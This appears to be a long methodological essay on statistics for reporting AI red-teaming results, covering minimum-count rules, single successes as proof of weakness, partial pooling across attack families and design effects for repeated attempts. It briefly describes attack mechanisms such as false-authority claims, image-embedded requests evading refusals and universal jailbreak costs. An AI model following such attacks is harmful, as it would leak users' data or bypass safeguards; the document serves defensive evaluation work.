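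FAR.AI did not present the two zeros as proof of security. It reported that finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok and roughly $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, it put the cost at more than $14,200 because it had spent that much without finding one. It also stated that its attacks covered only some of what an attacker might try, that it had left out more complex and expensive methods, and that the costs assumed the use of its own tools.

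"More than $14,200" is still slightly too strong as a claim about the typical cost. If jailbreaks turned up at a steady average rate per dollar, a search expected to find three would find none about 5% of the time. The zeros are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with an average cost as low as a third of $14,200, or about $4,700. That is still about 17 times Gemini's figure, so a large gap between the models remains. For the random attacks alone, finding none in 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of such combinations that would work, if the combinations were drawn independently. Three hand-written translation attacks can't give a comparable bound.

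### Minimum-count rules

Official statisticians have long had to decide when a group is too small for a percentage. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules of the US agency that publishes figures on, for example, the share of children with high blood pressure. Leaving aside the extra checks for complex surveys, the agency handles a percentage as follows:

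- It suppresses the percentage if the group has fewer than 30 members.
- It suppresses the percentage if the exact 95% interval is 30 percentage points wide or more.
- If the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, it suppresses the percentage when the width is more than 130% of the percentage itself.
- If none or all of the group had the condition, and the result passes the other checks, a reviewer decides whether to show it.

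The National Center for Health Statistics needs automatic rules because its large reports contain too many figures to review one by one and often have no room for intervals. It now uses these standards for two of its main health surveys and prints an asterisk in place of an unreliable percentage, according to its *Statistical reliability of estimates*.

None of the six invented families would pass under these rules. The largest has 20 attacks, and the narrowest exact interval, for role-play, is about 40 points wide. Model A's total, 17 of 60, would pass, with an interval about 24 points wide, or 85% of the rate. The team could print 28% for the whole set, but no percentage for any family.

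Thirty attacks would often be too few as well. A family with 9 successes in 30 has an exact interval from 15% to 49%, which is too wide. At a 30% success rate, it takes about 40 attacks to get a narrow enough interval.

Because the rule compares the interval's width with the reported percentage, model B's result can pass or fail depending on whether the team reports successful or failed attacks. Its success rate of 13% has an exact interval from 6% to 25%. That is narrower than model A's interval, but its width is about 140% of the success rate, so the agency would suppress the figure. If the team instead reported that 87% of attacks failed, the interval would have the same width but be only about 22% of the percentage, and the figure would pass. Parker and colleagues recognise this problem and address it by showing the percentage that passes, with a footnote saying that its complement may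 be unreliable. A developer who reports refusals in red-teaming, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, could therefore meet the standard with results that would fail it as success rates.

Any single cut-off is a convention, since a rate from 30 attacks is hardly more trustworthy than one from 29. The National Center for Health Statistics uses different thresholds for different kinds of figure. In 2017 it required at least 20 events for rates such as deaths per head of population. In its newer standards for rates (2023), it asks for a sample size of at least 10 and allows an interval whose width is up to 160% of the rate. *Reliability of Estimates*, the agency's guidance for users of one survey, calls the standards for proportions "one set of guidelines". Bowyer and colleagues also decline to name a sample size above which the usual formula is safe, because the answer depends on the context.

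The number of items needed also depends on what testers already know. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argue that background knowledge can make small tests useful. They ran six well-known models ten times on each of 50 questions to learn how hard each question was for each model. They then placed a new model among the six based on its answers. With 20 questions, the most likely placement had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the probability fell below 50%, and neighbouring placements became hard to tell apart. So twenty items can support more than a simple success rate suggests, but only after extensive earlier testing on the same items. The questions also tested knowledge and reasoning, and a team that has just written four new attacks has no earlier results to draw on.

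A cut-off is still useful if the team sets it before testing, because the team then cannot drop a bad percentage for one family and keep a flattering one for another family of the same size. But red-team reports should not replace figures with an asterisk, as the health agency does. The agency suppresses figures partly because its readers would otherwise quote "50%" without seeing that it came from four people. Printing "2 of 4" avoids most of that danger and keeps the information. The agency's rules allow something similar in shorter reports, where analysts may show an unreliable figure if they justify it and label it as unreliable.

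### One success proves a weakness

A security team needs to know that an attack can work before it needs to know how often. If an attacker can make an agent forward a user's login codes, the developer has to fix the problem whether one attack in four works or one in forty. One success is therefore enough to show that a fix is needed, provided that the team can reproduce it.

Reproducing a result rules out a judge's mistake and gives the developer a way to test a fix. But AI models are partly random, so an attack may not work every time. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of attempts. Ten further attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, and it would take 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of a second success. A team that cannot repeat a serious result within ten attempts should report it as unreproduced, keep the original record, and not conclude that it was a fluke.

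Past red-teaming exercises give some support to this way of working. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, five run by AI companies and one at the DEF CON hacker convention. In all six, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Six exercises chosen from public reports cannot show how often this happens, and companies may be more likely to publicise exercises that found something. Still, they show that open-ended searching can add to standard tests, which only measure kinds of harm someone has already thought of.

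Microsoft's red team draws a similar distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. One of its eight lessons is that red-teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark makes it easy to compare models on a common set of questions. Red-teaming takes more human effort but can find new kinds of harm, as well as risks that depend on where a product is used.

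They present their findings as written cases with a fixed structure: the system, the person the team imitated, the techniques and steps, the weakness, and the impact. In one case, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared inside an image. In another, a video-processing application contained an outdated software component through which an attacker could reach internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Neither case includes a success rate, and a rate would add little to the second.

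The argument is weaker for harmful content than for conventional software flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that conventional flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. After one harmful answer from an AI model, the team may not know how likely the same prompt is to work again, why it worked, which other prompts would have the same effect, or whether everyone would consider the answer harmful. Microsoft's team does count results when frequency matters. To look for gender bias in an image generator, for example, it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

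Existence proofs can also become trivial. Attackers in the hijacking competition succeeded at least once against all 13 models, so a single success did not distinguish the best model from the worst. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that no system is completely secure, and describe the practical goal as making an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. Each case should therefore include how much damage the attack could do and how much time, skill and access it took. An attack that took a novice two hours is a very different finding from one that took a team of specialists two months, even if each appears in the table as one success.

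For false authority, the invented report could have this entry: "Two of four attacks succeeded. In the more serious one, the attacker claimed to be a system administrator and obtained another customer's address. The attack took one tester about an hour. It worked in 18 of 20 further attempts." The last figure is a useful success rate (Wilson interval 70% to 97%) for that attack, but not for the whole family. Repeating an attack often takes much less work than writing one, so even a family of four can include attacks whose success rates are well measured.

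Publishing detailed accounts of cases can help attackers. Feffer and colleagues found specific examples of harmful behaviour in the public reports of only three of the six exercises, so readers of the other reports had to take more on trust. A team can publish the mechanism, consequence and counts, and give the exact wording only to the developer, but then outsiders cannot reproduce the result.

### Whether cases can show progress

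The main objection is that a collection of cases does not show whether a system is getting safer. A developer could describe five alarming attacks this year and five next year, and readers could not tell whether the system had improved, the testers had got better, or neither. Feffer and colleagues found this problem in the six exercises they studied. Every exercise uncovered risky behaviour, but none led the company to withhold the model. The reports often gave few details of the fixes, and there was no standard way to report improvement, so it was difficult to judge whether anyone had dealt with the risks.

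Supporters of cases can reply that rerunning an old attack directly tests a fix. If the attack that worked on 18 of 20 attempts fails on all 20 after an update, its true success rate per attempt is at most about 14%, by the bound for zero successes. No comparison of families could show as clearly that this weakness has shrunk. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles, on its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks, so each round has to include a search for new failures as well as the old attacks.

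This only partly answers the objection. A developer can train a model to refuse four known attacks without making it resist new ones. If false authority went from 2 of 4 to 0 of 4, its true success rate could still be as high as 53%, even if the four attacks were new. The team would have to write many new variants after each repair before it could say that the family's success rate had fallen.

A team can often make a statement about progress from the whole set when the individual families are too small to support one. If model B were the successor to model A, the team could report that nine of the 17 attacks that succeeded against A no longer worked against B, and that no attack that failed against A worked against B. For transparency, Feffer and colleagues recommend that red-team reports state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer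 did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. They also want reports to name important risks that the team knowingly left untested. In the invented set, that would include any important languages that the translation attacks did not cover.

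## The case for estimating all strata together

Supporters of partial pooling think that requiring a minimum count before reporting a percentage wastes information. Four false-authority attacks are weak evidence about that family, but the other 56 attacks also help because they show how vulnerable model A is in general. A statistical model can combine the two, giving more weight to a family's own results when it has more attacks. Every family then gets an estimate, and nobody has to decide when a group is large enough to report.

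### The model

Number the families from *j* = 1 to 6. Family *j* has *nⱼ* attacks, of which *kⱼ* succeed, and an unknown true success rate *pⱼ*. The model is

*kⱼ* ~ Binomial(*nⱼ*, *pⱼ*)

logit(*pⱼ*) = *m* + *uⱼ*

*uⱼ* ~ Normal(0, *s*).

In the first line, each attack in family *j* succeeds with probability *pⱼ*, independently of the others. In the second, logit(*p*) is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It converts a rate between 0% and 100% into a number that can take any value, so the model can add and subtract without producing an impossible rate. The log-odds of a typical family are *m*, and *uⱼ* is how far family *j* is above or below that. In the third line, these distances follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation *s*, the spread.

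The spread, *s*, controls how much each family's results affect the estimates for the others. If a typical family has a rate of 28%, a spread of 0.1 puts 95% of families' true rates between 25% and 32%, and a spread of 1 puts them between 5% and 74%. When *s* is near zero, the families are practically alike, so the model gives them all the overall rate. When *s* is large, one family's results are of little use in estimating another's rate, so the estimates stay close to the raw rates. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) calls these extremes complete pooling and no pooling, and describes partial pooling as the compromise.

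For averages that follow a bell curve, their formula for the compromise is

(*y*/*e*² + *μ*/*s*²) / (1/*e*² + 1/*s*²),

where *y* is the group's own average, *e* is its standard error, *μ* is the overall average and *s* is again the spread between groups. A small group has a large *e*, so its own average counts for less. Gelman and colleagues demonstrate this with a trial of support for premature babies at eight sites. When they cut one site from 138 children to a random 30, its estimate moved much closer to the overall effect.

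### The six families by hand

Estimating *m* and *s* takes software, but a simpler version fits on one line. It replaces the bell curve with a Beta distribution and fixes the amount of pooling in advance:

(*k* + 10 × 0.283) / (*n* + 10).

Here 0.283 is the overall success rate, 17 of 60, and 10 is an assumed prior strength. The formula treats each family as if it had ten extra attacks that succeeded at the overall rate, which adds 2.83 successes. For false authority, the estimate is (2 + 2.83)/(4 + 10), or 34.5%. Equivalently, the family's own rate gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 10) and the overall rate gets the rest.

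| Family | Result | Raw rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 2 of 4 | 50% | 29% | 34.5% |
| Gradual escalation | 3 of 7 | 43% | 41% | 34.3% |
| Hidden instructions | 6 of 16 | 38% | 62% | 34.0% |
| Role-play | 5 of 20 | 25% | 67% | 26.1% |
| Translation | 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% | 21.8% |
| Encoded text | 1 of 10 | 10% | 50% | 19.2% |

The top three families were 12 percentage points apart in the raw results and are now within half a point of each other. Translation now ranks above encoded text, although none of its three attacks succeeded. Nine failures in ten attacks are stronger evidence of a low success rate than three failures in three, so the formula pulls the estimate for encoded text less far towards 28%.

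Pooling reduces the typical error if the assumptions hold. Suppose families' true rates vary around 28.3% with a standard deviation of about 14 points, as a prior strength of 10 implies. For a family of four attacks, the typical error would be 21 points for the raw rate, 14 for the overall rate and 11 for the pooled estimate. With twenty attacks, the gain is much smaller, with a typical error of 10 points for the raw rate and 8 for the pooled estimate.

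Estimating the strata together also narrows the intervals. The 95% interval for false authority is 13% to 60%, compared with 15% to 85% by the Wilson method, and the interval for translation is 5% to 47%. Both of the new intervals are too narrow, because the simple formula treats the 28.3% and the 10 as if they were known exactly.

### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's software package for AI evaluations, which uses the same model with more levels. Questions are grouped into subdomains and subdomains into domains, and each level has its own spread. The paper applies the package to three problems, none of which involves red-teaming.

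The first example estimated how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model's estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), close to the raw scores. Averaging over all the answers would give about 78%, because there were five times as many reasoning questions. The model's estimate of overall performance was instead midway between the two domains. A red team could also weight its families equally, so that the largest ones don't dominate the overall figure.

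The second problem was to compare Claude with GPT-4o on four sets of questions. The results were similar to those of ordinary significance tests, as expected with hundreds or thousands of answers in each set.

The third used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task for each model. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, which predicted the data better than a version without task-level variation. They found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

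Luettgau and colleagues say that their method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Ten repeats per task is below 20, but the GAIA data contained 11,650 observations in total, and the model could estimate the spread from 165 tasks. The paper also doesn't compare its small-sample estimates with a known answer. It shows that an analyst can fit such a model to sparse data, but not that the estimate for a family of four attacks is accurate.

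Two of the package's example settings would be risky in a small red-team set. For the coding and reasoning data, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that strongly favours spreads below 0.2. It did little harm there because thousands of answers outweighed it. With a spread of 0.1, though, the estimates for all six invented families would fall between 28% and 29%.

The other is a rule that treats two results as equivalent when one's interval lies inside the other's. Hidden instructions has a pooled interval of 17% to 53%, which lies inside false authority's 13% to 60%, so the team could call the two mechanisms equally effective after only four attacks in one of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software is recommended in its documentation for analysts who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models, so it is not meant to make these choices for them.

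### Tests against larger samples

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, could check their predictions against something close to a known answer. They took 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark with 80 recorded attempts at each task, kept only five attempts per task, and predicted the results of 60 attempts. One target was the chance that all 60 attempts succeed. The other was the chance of at least one success, averaged over budgets of 1 to 60 attempts, which is close to what a red team wants to know about a persistent attacker. Their model estimates one distribution of success rates for all the tasks together.

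| Benchmark collection | Tasks | Average error, raw rates | Average error, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30–53 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |

Pooling helped in all three collections, and most in the one with thousands of tasks, although Tironi and colleagues note that the collections also differ in models and difficulty. It helped only when the target required more attempts than they had observed. Otherwise, the standard direct estimate was more accurate in every comparison, and they recommend using it. Their targets also describe a whole collection of tasks, while a red team often wants the rate for one family.

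*Benchmarks as Random Variables* applies a related model to repeated runs of AI agents. The agents' ranking hardly changed between methods (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. For large benchmarks, then, the main benefit of a hierarchical model may be more accurate uncertainty intervals.

### Comparison with the cluster bootstrap

The main alternative for grouped data is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples groups and keeps everything in each group it draws. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with a more conservative version, the hierarchical bootstrap, which also reflects random variation within groups. Neither requires a prior, but with six families, each family is missing from about a third of the resamples.

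Twenty groups can also be too few. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful answers, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, even though the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. A few resamples in which harmful compliance hardly varied had distorted the standard errors. Successful attacks on a well-defended model are also rare, so red teams should expect the same problem. The paper on classifiers proposes adding small artificial counts to stabilize the bootstrap when samples are small and rates are extreme, which reintroduces a weak prior.

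*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML paper, compares four methods: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, the cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two ignore the grouping and gave biased estimates that could suggest false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models were the most stable, and their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

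A red team needs estimates that are accurate as well as stable. A method that always returned 28% would be perfectly stable, and a tight prior pushes estimates toward a fixed value in the same way. The paper also reports less bias on question-and-answer benchmarks, which is better evidence, but those benchmarks are much larger than a hand-written red-team set. The paper also doesn't seem to be independent confirmation. It uses the HiBayES software, and ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), the programme of a workshop at the conference, lists the five HiBayES authors among its contributors.

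### Fewer false differences

Six families make 15 pairs, and the more pairs a reader compares, the likelier it is that one looks different by chance. The usual remedy is to widen every interval. Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling deals with much of the problem by moving the estimates closer together instead. In their bell-curve model, pooling multiplies the ratio of a difference to its uncertainty by

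1 / √(1 + *e*²/*s*²).

If the standard error *e* is 12.5 and the spread *s* is 5, this factor is 0.37, so a difference must be nearly three times as large to count as significant as it would without pooling. If *s* is much larger than *e*, the factor is close to 1 and pooling changes little.

A simulation based on a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test, in eight schools compared results with and without pooling. Each of the 1,000 simulated studies had true effects drawn with a spread of 5 points, plus realistic noise, and covered all 28 pairs of schools. Without pooling, 7% of comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. Pooling reduced the share of studies with at least one significant difference from 47% to 5%.

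However, the pooled analysis also finds fewer real differences. These figures imply that the raw analysis got the direction right in about 4.4% of all comparisons and the pooled one in about 0.4%. Neither is much use for ranking schools whose effects are that similar, but the pooled analysis produces far fewer false claims. When the true differences are large, pooling need not be so conservative. For average mathematics scores in US states, Gelman and colleagues' model supported more confident comparisons than the correction that official statisticians were using.

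### Estimating the spread from six families

The model's estimates depend on how much families differ, and six small families provide very little information about that. The best-fitting spread for the invented set is zero, because the raw rates differ by about as much as chance would produce if every family had a true rate of 28%. An analyst who used this best fit would report 28% for all six families. But the counts are nearly half as likely under a prior strength of 10 as under zero spread, so the data barely distinguish identical families from quite different ones.

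The best-fitting spread for the eight schools was also zero, although the raw effects ran from −3 to 28 points. A full Bayesian analysis averages over all the plausible spreads instead of choosing one, and it gave estimates from 5 to 11 points. With so few groups, however, the prior on the spread still affects the estimates.

Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that a prior is at least an explicit assumption, which other researchers can criticise. They also suggest basing the prior on past evaluations and checking before the analysis that it implies sensible results. For attack families, past results support a wide range of priors. In a human red-teaming challenge, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) found success rates across seven families ranging from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for poisoning attacks. That gap corresponds to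 a spread of roughly 0.26, or a prior strength of about 70. But the two jailbreak methods that Maple and colleagues ran on Mistral-7B averaged 39.7% and 15.9%, which suggests a spread of about 1.1 and a strength of only 5. Both conversions are rough, and the second is based on only two methods.

A team can therefore repeat the calculation with several priors:

| Family | Result | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 70 |
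|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 2 of 4 | 38.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Gradual escalation | 3 of 7 | 36.8% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Hidden instructions | 6 of 16 | 35.3% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Role-play | 5 of 20 | 25.7% | 26.1% | 27.6% |
| Translation | 0 of 3 | 17.7% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Encoded text | 1 of 10 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 26.0% |

The order of the families depends on the strength of the prior. At a strength of about 13, the top three families all have an estimate of one third, and at higher strengths their order reverses, with hidden instructions first and false authority third. Below a strength of about 3, translation falls back below encoded text. Because the order changes with an assumed number, the pooled estimates shouldn't be used to rank the families. The estimate for role-play, the largest family, changes by only two points across the table, so it is much safer to quote.

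### Families that differ for known reasons

Pooling also assumes that the families are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, nobody has reason to expect a higher rate in one than in another. Red-teamers often do have such reasons. For example, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used four attack families, and the three that relied on persuasion or on adapting to the target's answers produced 94% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% against Fable 5. These shares partly reflect how many attempts each family received, but a tester who had read them would probably expect an adaptive attack to do better than a fixed prompt.

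In the invented set, gradual escalation is the only family that develops over a conversation. If such attacks are usually stronger than single requests, pulling its estimate towards those of the five single-request families makes it too low. The estimate could instead be too high, because the stronger type of attack varied by model in Cisco's tests.

Gelman and colleagues' answer is to put what is known into the model. For conversational attacks, the second line becomes

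logit(*pⱼ*) = *m* + *b* × *xⱼ* + *uⱼ*,

where *xⱼ* is 1 for a family of conversational attacks and 0 for the others, and *b* is the difference this makes to the log-odds. The model then pulls each family towards the expected rate for families of its type. The same remedy applies to crossed breakdowns. Gelman and colleagues warn against treating 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as 120 interchangeable groups, and a red team should be equally wary of pooling every combination of family and topic as if the labels meant nothing.

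Only one of the six families is conversational, so the data cannot separate *b* from that family's own *uⱼ*, and the estimate of *b* would come almost entirely from the prior. Differences between individual attacks are more promising to model, because there are sixty attacks. The team could rate each goal's difficulty before testing and include the rating in the model, much as Luettgau and colleagues included task difficulty for GAIA.

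### The dangerous outlier

The most serious objection for safety work is that pooling can hide an exceptional weakness. Suppose false authority really works 90% of the time and all four false-authority attacks in the set succeed. The set's total rises to 19 of 60, or 31.7%, and the pooled estimate for false authority is (4 + 3.17)/14, or 51%, which is 39 points too low. If the overall rate stayed at 31.7%, the estimate would exceed 80% only after 25 successes in 25 attacks.

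In a milder case from the coaching study, one school had a raw effect of 28 points with a standard error of 15, and pooling cut it to 11. This was reasonable, since a noisy result far above the others is usually partly luck. But the calculation treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. A developer who overestimates the risk from false authority wastes some time on it, while one who underestimates it may release a system that almost anyone can break.

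Supporters can change the model to allow for outliers, for example by replacing the bell curve with a distribution that gives extreme families a higher probability. The model then pulls a clear outlier less strongly towards the other families. This helps more in larger families, because four attacks are rarely enough to show clearly that a family is an outlier.

A simpler safeguard is to print the raw counts beside the pooled estimates. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a red-team study of how language and images affect jailbreaks, fits a Bayesian model to attack success and also reports the observed success rates. In the outlier example, readers would see "4 of 4" next to 51% and could investigate the family despite the lower estimate. A team more worried about missing a weakness than about a false alarm can also prioritize families by the upper ends of their intervals.

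## What counts as one attack

Counts, intervals and pooled estimates all depend on *n*, and a team has some freedom in choosing it. Suppose a results table lists "role-play, 16 of 40". The 40 could be 40 different attacks, or four attacks that the team tried ten times each, with 8, 6, 2 and 0 successes. The Wilson interval is 26% to 55% either way, but in the second case it is much too narrow for a claim about role-play attacks in general.

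### Five possible units

| Unit | One trial is | Question that the success rate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One thing the attacker wants, by any method | How many of these goals can an attacker reach somehow? |
| Attack | One design aimed at one goal | How many attacks of this kind work? |
| Response | One run of an attack | How often does this attack work? |
| Conversation | One exchange from the first message to the last | How often does an exchange like this end in a success? |
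| Campaign | One tester or program that keeps adapting until it succeeds or gives up | How often does an attacker like this get through? |

The four role-play attacks have a success rate of 40% by response. Three of the four succeeded at least once, so the rate by attack is 75%. If all four had the same goal, the rate by goal is 100%, or one out of one. All three figures are correct, though the 75% would probably have been lower with only two tries per attack.

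*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, says that the unit of analysis has to match the claim. Pseudoreplication is the statistical term for treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent.

### Why related attempts carry less information

When an attack has already failed nine times, the team learns little from a tenth failure and much more from trying a new attack.

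To put a number on this, write *v* for the variance of one verdict and *r* for the correlation between two verdicts in the same group. The sum of *m* unrelated verdicts has variance *mv*. If the verdicts are related, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds *rv*, so the variance becomes *mv* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The second factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* explains. The effective number of attacks is the number of responses divided by the design effect. It is the number of unrelated attacks that would give as much information as those responses.

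For four attacks with ten attempts each and *r* = 0.5:

1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.
2. The effective number is 40/5.5, or about 7.
3. With 7.3 in place of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 14% to 72%, twice as wide as before.

The forty responses would count as forty attacks if *r* were 0 and as four if *r* were 1. An *r* of 1 is possible because some models can run in a deterministic mode, in which the same input always produces the same output, so ten attempts at an attack produce the same response ten times.

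Running the same four attacks more often barely helps. A hundred attempts each would raise the effective number from 7.3 to 7.9, and no number of attempts could raise it above 4/0.5 = 8. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out a similar case for test questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% (*r* = 1/3). Asking each question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance, asking four times removes half, and unlimited repeats would remove only two thirds. A team that wants to know about a whole family should therefore stop after a few attempts per attack and spend the remaining time writing new ones.

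None of this applies if the team only wants to know how these four attacks would do on a rerun. *New Report* (February 2026), from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. For the fixed set, the simple interval is too wide, because the choice of questions adds no random variation. The same distinction applies to attacks, so forty responses are good evidence about the four known attacks but weak evidence about role-play in general.

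### When all forty attempts fail

Related attempts are also more likely to fail together, so a row of zeros from them is weaker evidence of a low success rate than the same number of zeros from unrelated attempts. Bandana Kaur makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from July 2026. Suppose none of the forty responses had been a success. If they were unrelated, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 7%. If each of the four attacks always gave the same result, the team would effectively have 0 successes in 4 attempts, and the bound would be 53%.

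Kaur also warns against putting the effective number into formulas for exact intervals, which need a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a model such as the beta-binomial, which gives each attack its own success rate. With *r* = 0.5, this model puts the bound for the forty failures at 24%, while the formula for zero successes gives 34% with *n* = 7.3. So the effective number shows roughly how much a team knows, and the interval of 14% to 72% above is only approximate.

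### Estimating the correlation

Verdicts vary because some attacks are stronger than others and because the same attack doesn't always give the same result. *r* is the share of the variance that comes from differences in attack strength. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) similarly splits the variance in AI agents' results into differences in task difficulty and an agent's inconsistency on the same task.

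One way to estimate *r* is to compare the variance of the attacks' success rates with the variance expected from chance alone. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this method for repeated judgments by AI models. The four role-play attacks had success rates of 80%, 60%, 20% and 0%, which have a variance of 0.133. If all four had a true rate of 40%, ten attempts each would produce a variance of about 0.4 × 0.6/10 = 0.024. The ratio of the two variances, 5.6, is the estimated design effect, which gives an *r* of (5.6 − 1)/9, or 0.51.

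This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four success rates. Leaving out the attack that succeeded six times raises it to 0.76, and leaving out the one that never succeeded lowers it to 0.31. The forty responses could therefore provide as much information as five unrelated attacks or as eleven.

With few attacks, the estimate can come out below zero. If the true *r* is 0.1, this happens about a third of the time with four attacks and ten attempts each. Researchers usually report such an estimate as zero, but *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) notes that a negative estimate only means the design could not separate the effect from noise. A team that gets one shouldn't conclude that its forty results are independent. If each attack ran only once, as in the invented set of sixty, the results can't show how consistent an attack is.

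A team with small families can estimate one *r* for the whole set, as long as it first calculates the variances within each family. Otherwise, differences between families would look like correlation between attempts. For example, in one comparison from *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, the design effect was 3.83 when calculated within the two groups and 5.35 when calculated across them.

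The other option is to borrow a correlation from earlier work. In the same study, answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller's standard errors for three benchmarks imply correlations of roughly 0.09, 0.28 and 0.54. At those correlations, forty responses to four attacks would give as much information as about 22, 11 or 7 independent ones. None of these studies measured attacks, so a team that borrows a correlation should try several.

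Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which avoid *r* by using the observed differences between groups directly. But they tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), which proposes a test of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Four attacks would make only four groups, far fewer than either number. In simulations of grouped questions by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals also contained the true rate too rarely when samples were small.

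### Rewordings and templates

A team that writes one role-play story and rewords it ten times has ten prompts based on one idea. The rewordings are unlikely to all produce the same result, since small changes can matter a lot, as they did for the encoding attacks that Maple and colleagues tested. With *r* = 0.8, ten rewordings would count as 10/8.2, or 1.2 attacks. With *r* = 0.3, they would count as 2.7.

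Translations are a similar case. MGSM is a mathematics test with 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 problems into several languages. When Miller treated the translations of each problem as a group, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. That is a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. A red team that translates one harmful request into ten languages likewise shouldn't assume it has as much evidence as ten independent attacks would give.

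A template is a fixed text with a gap for the goal. Filling it with ten goals gives ten attacks by the definition used here, because each has a different goal, but they all depend on the same trick. Even a weak correlation between their results can greatly increase the design effect when a template is used many times. Kaur calculates that with *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25.

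FAR.AI's researchers had to deal with this when they estimated what it costs to break a model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compare a model that falls to ten variations of one technique with a model that falls to ten different techniques. A raw count would treat the two alike, although the second has more weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore list the components of each attack, leave out those that every attack shares, and measure the overlap between two attacks as

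components in both / components in either.

If ten attacks count equally and every pair has an overlap of 0.5, their formula gives an effective number of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. The denominator is the design effect, with overlap in place of correlation.

A small team could use this method, because it needs only a list of components and works even if each attack ran once. Its weakness is that similar attacks don't always succeed and fail together. Two attacks might share four of five components, and the fifth could determine whether each attack succeeds.

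For a family as small as false authority, a plain description such as "four attacks based on two ideas" may be enough. Readers then know that a result of 2 of 4 could come from a single idea.

### Attacks by the same person

Attacks by one tester tend to resemble one another because people have habits. In the hijacking competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for 88% of the activity. If they also made 88% of the attempts, they made about 239,000 in total, or almost 4,800 each on average. Even if the correlation between two attempts by the same person were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 49, and the group's attempts would provide about as much information as 4,900 independent ones.

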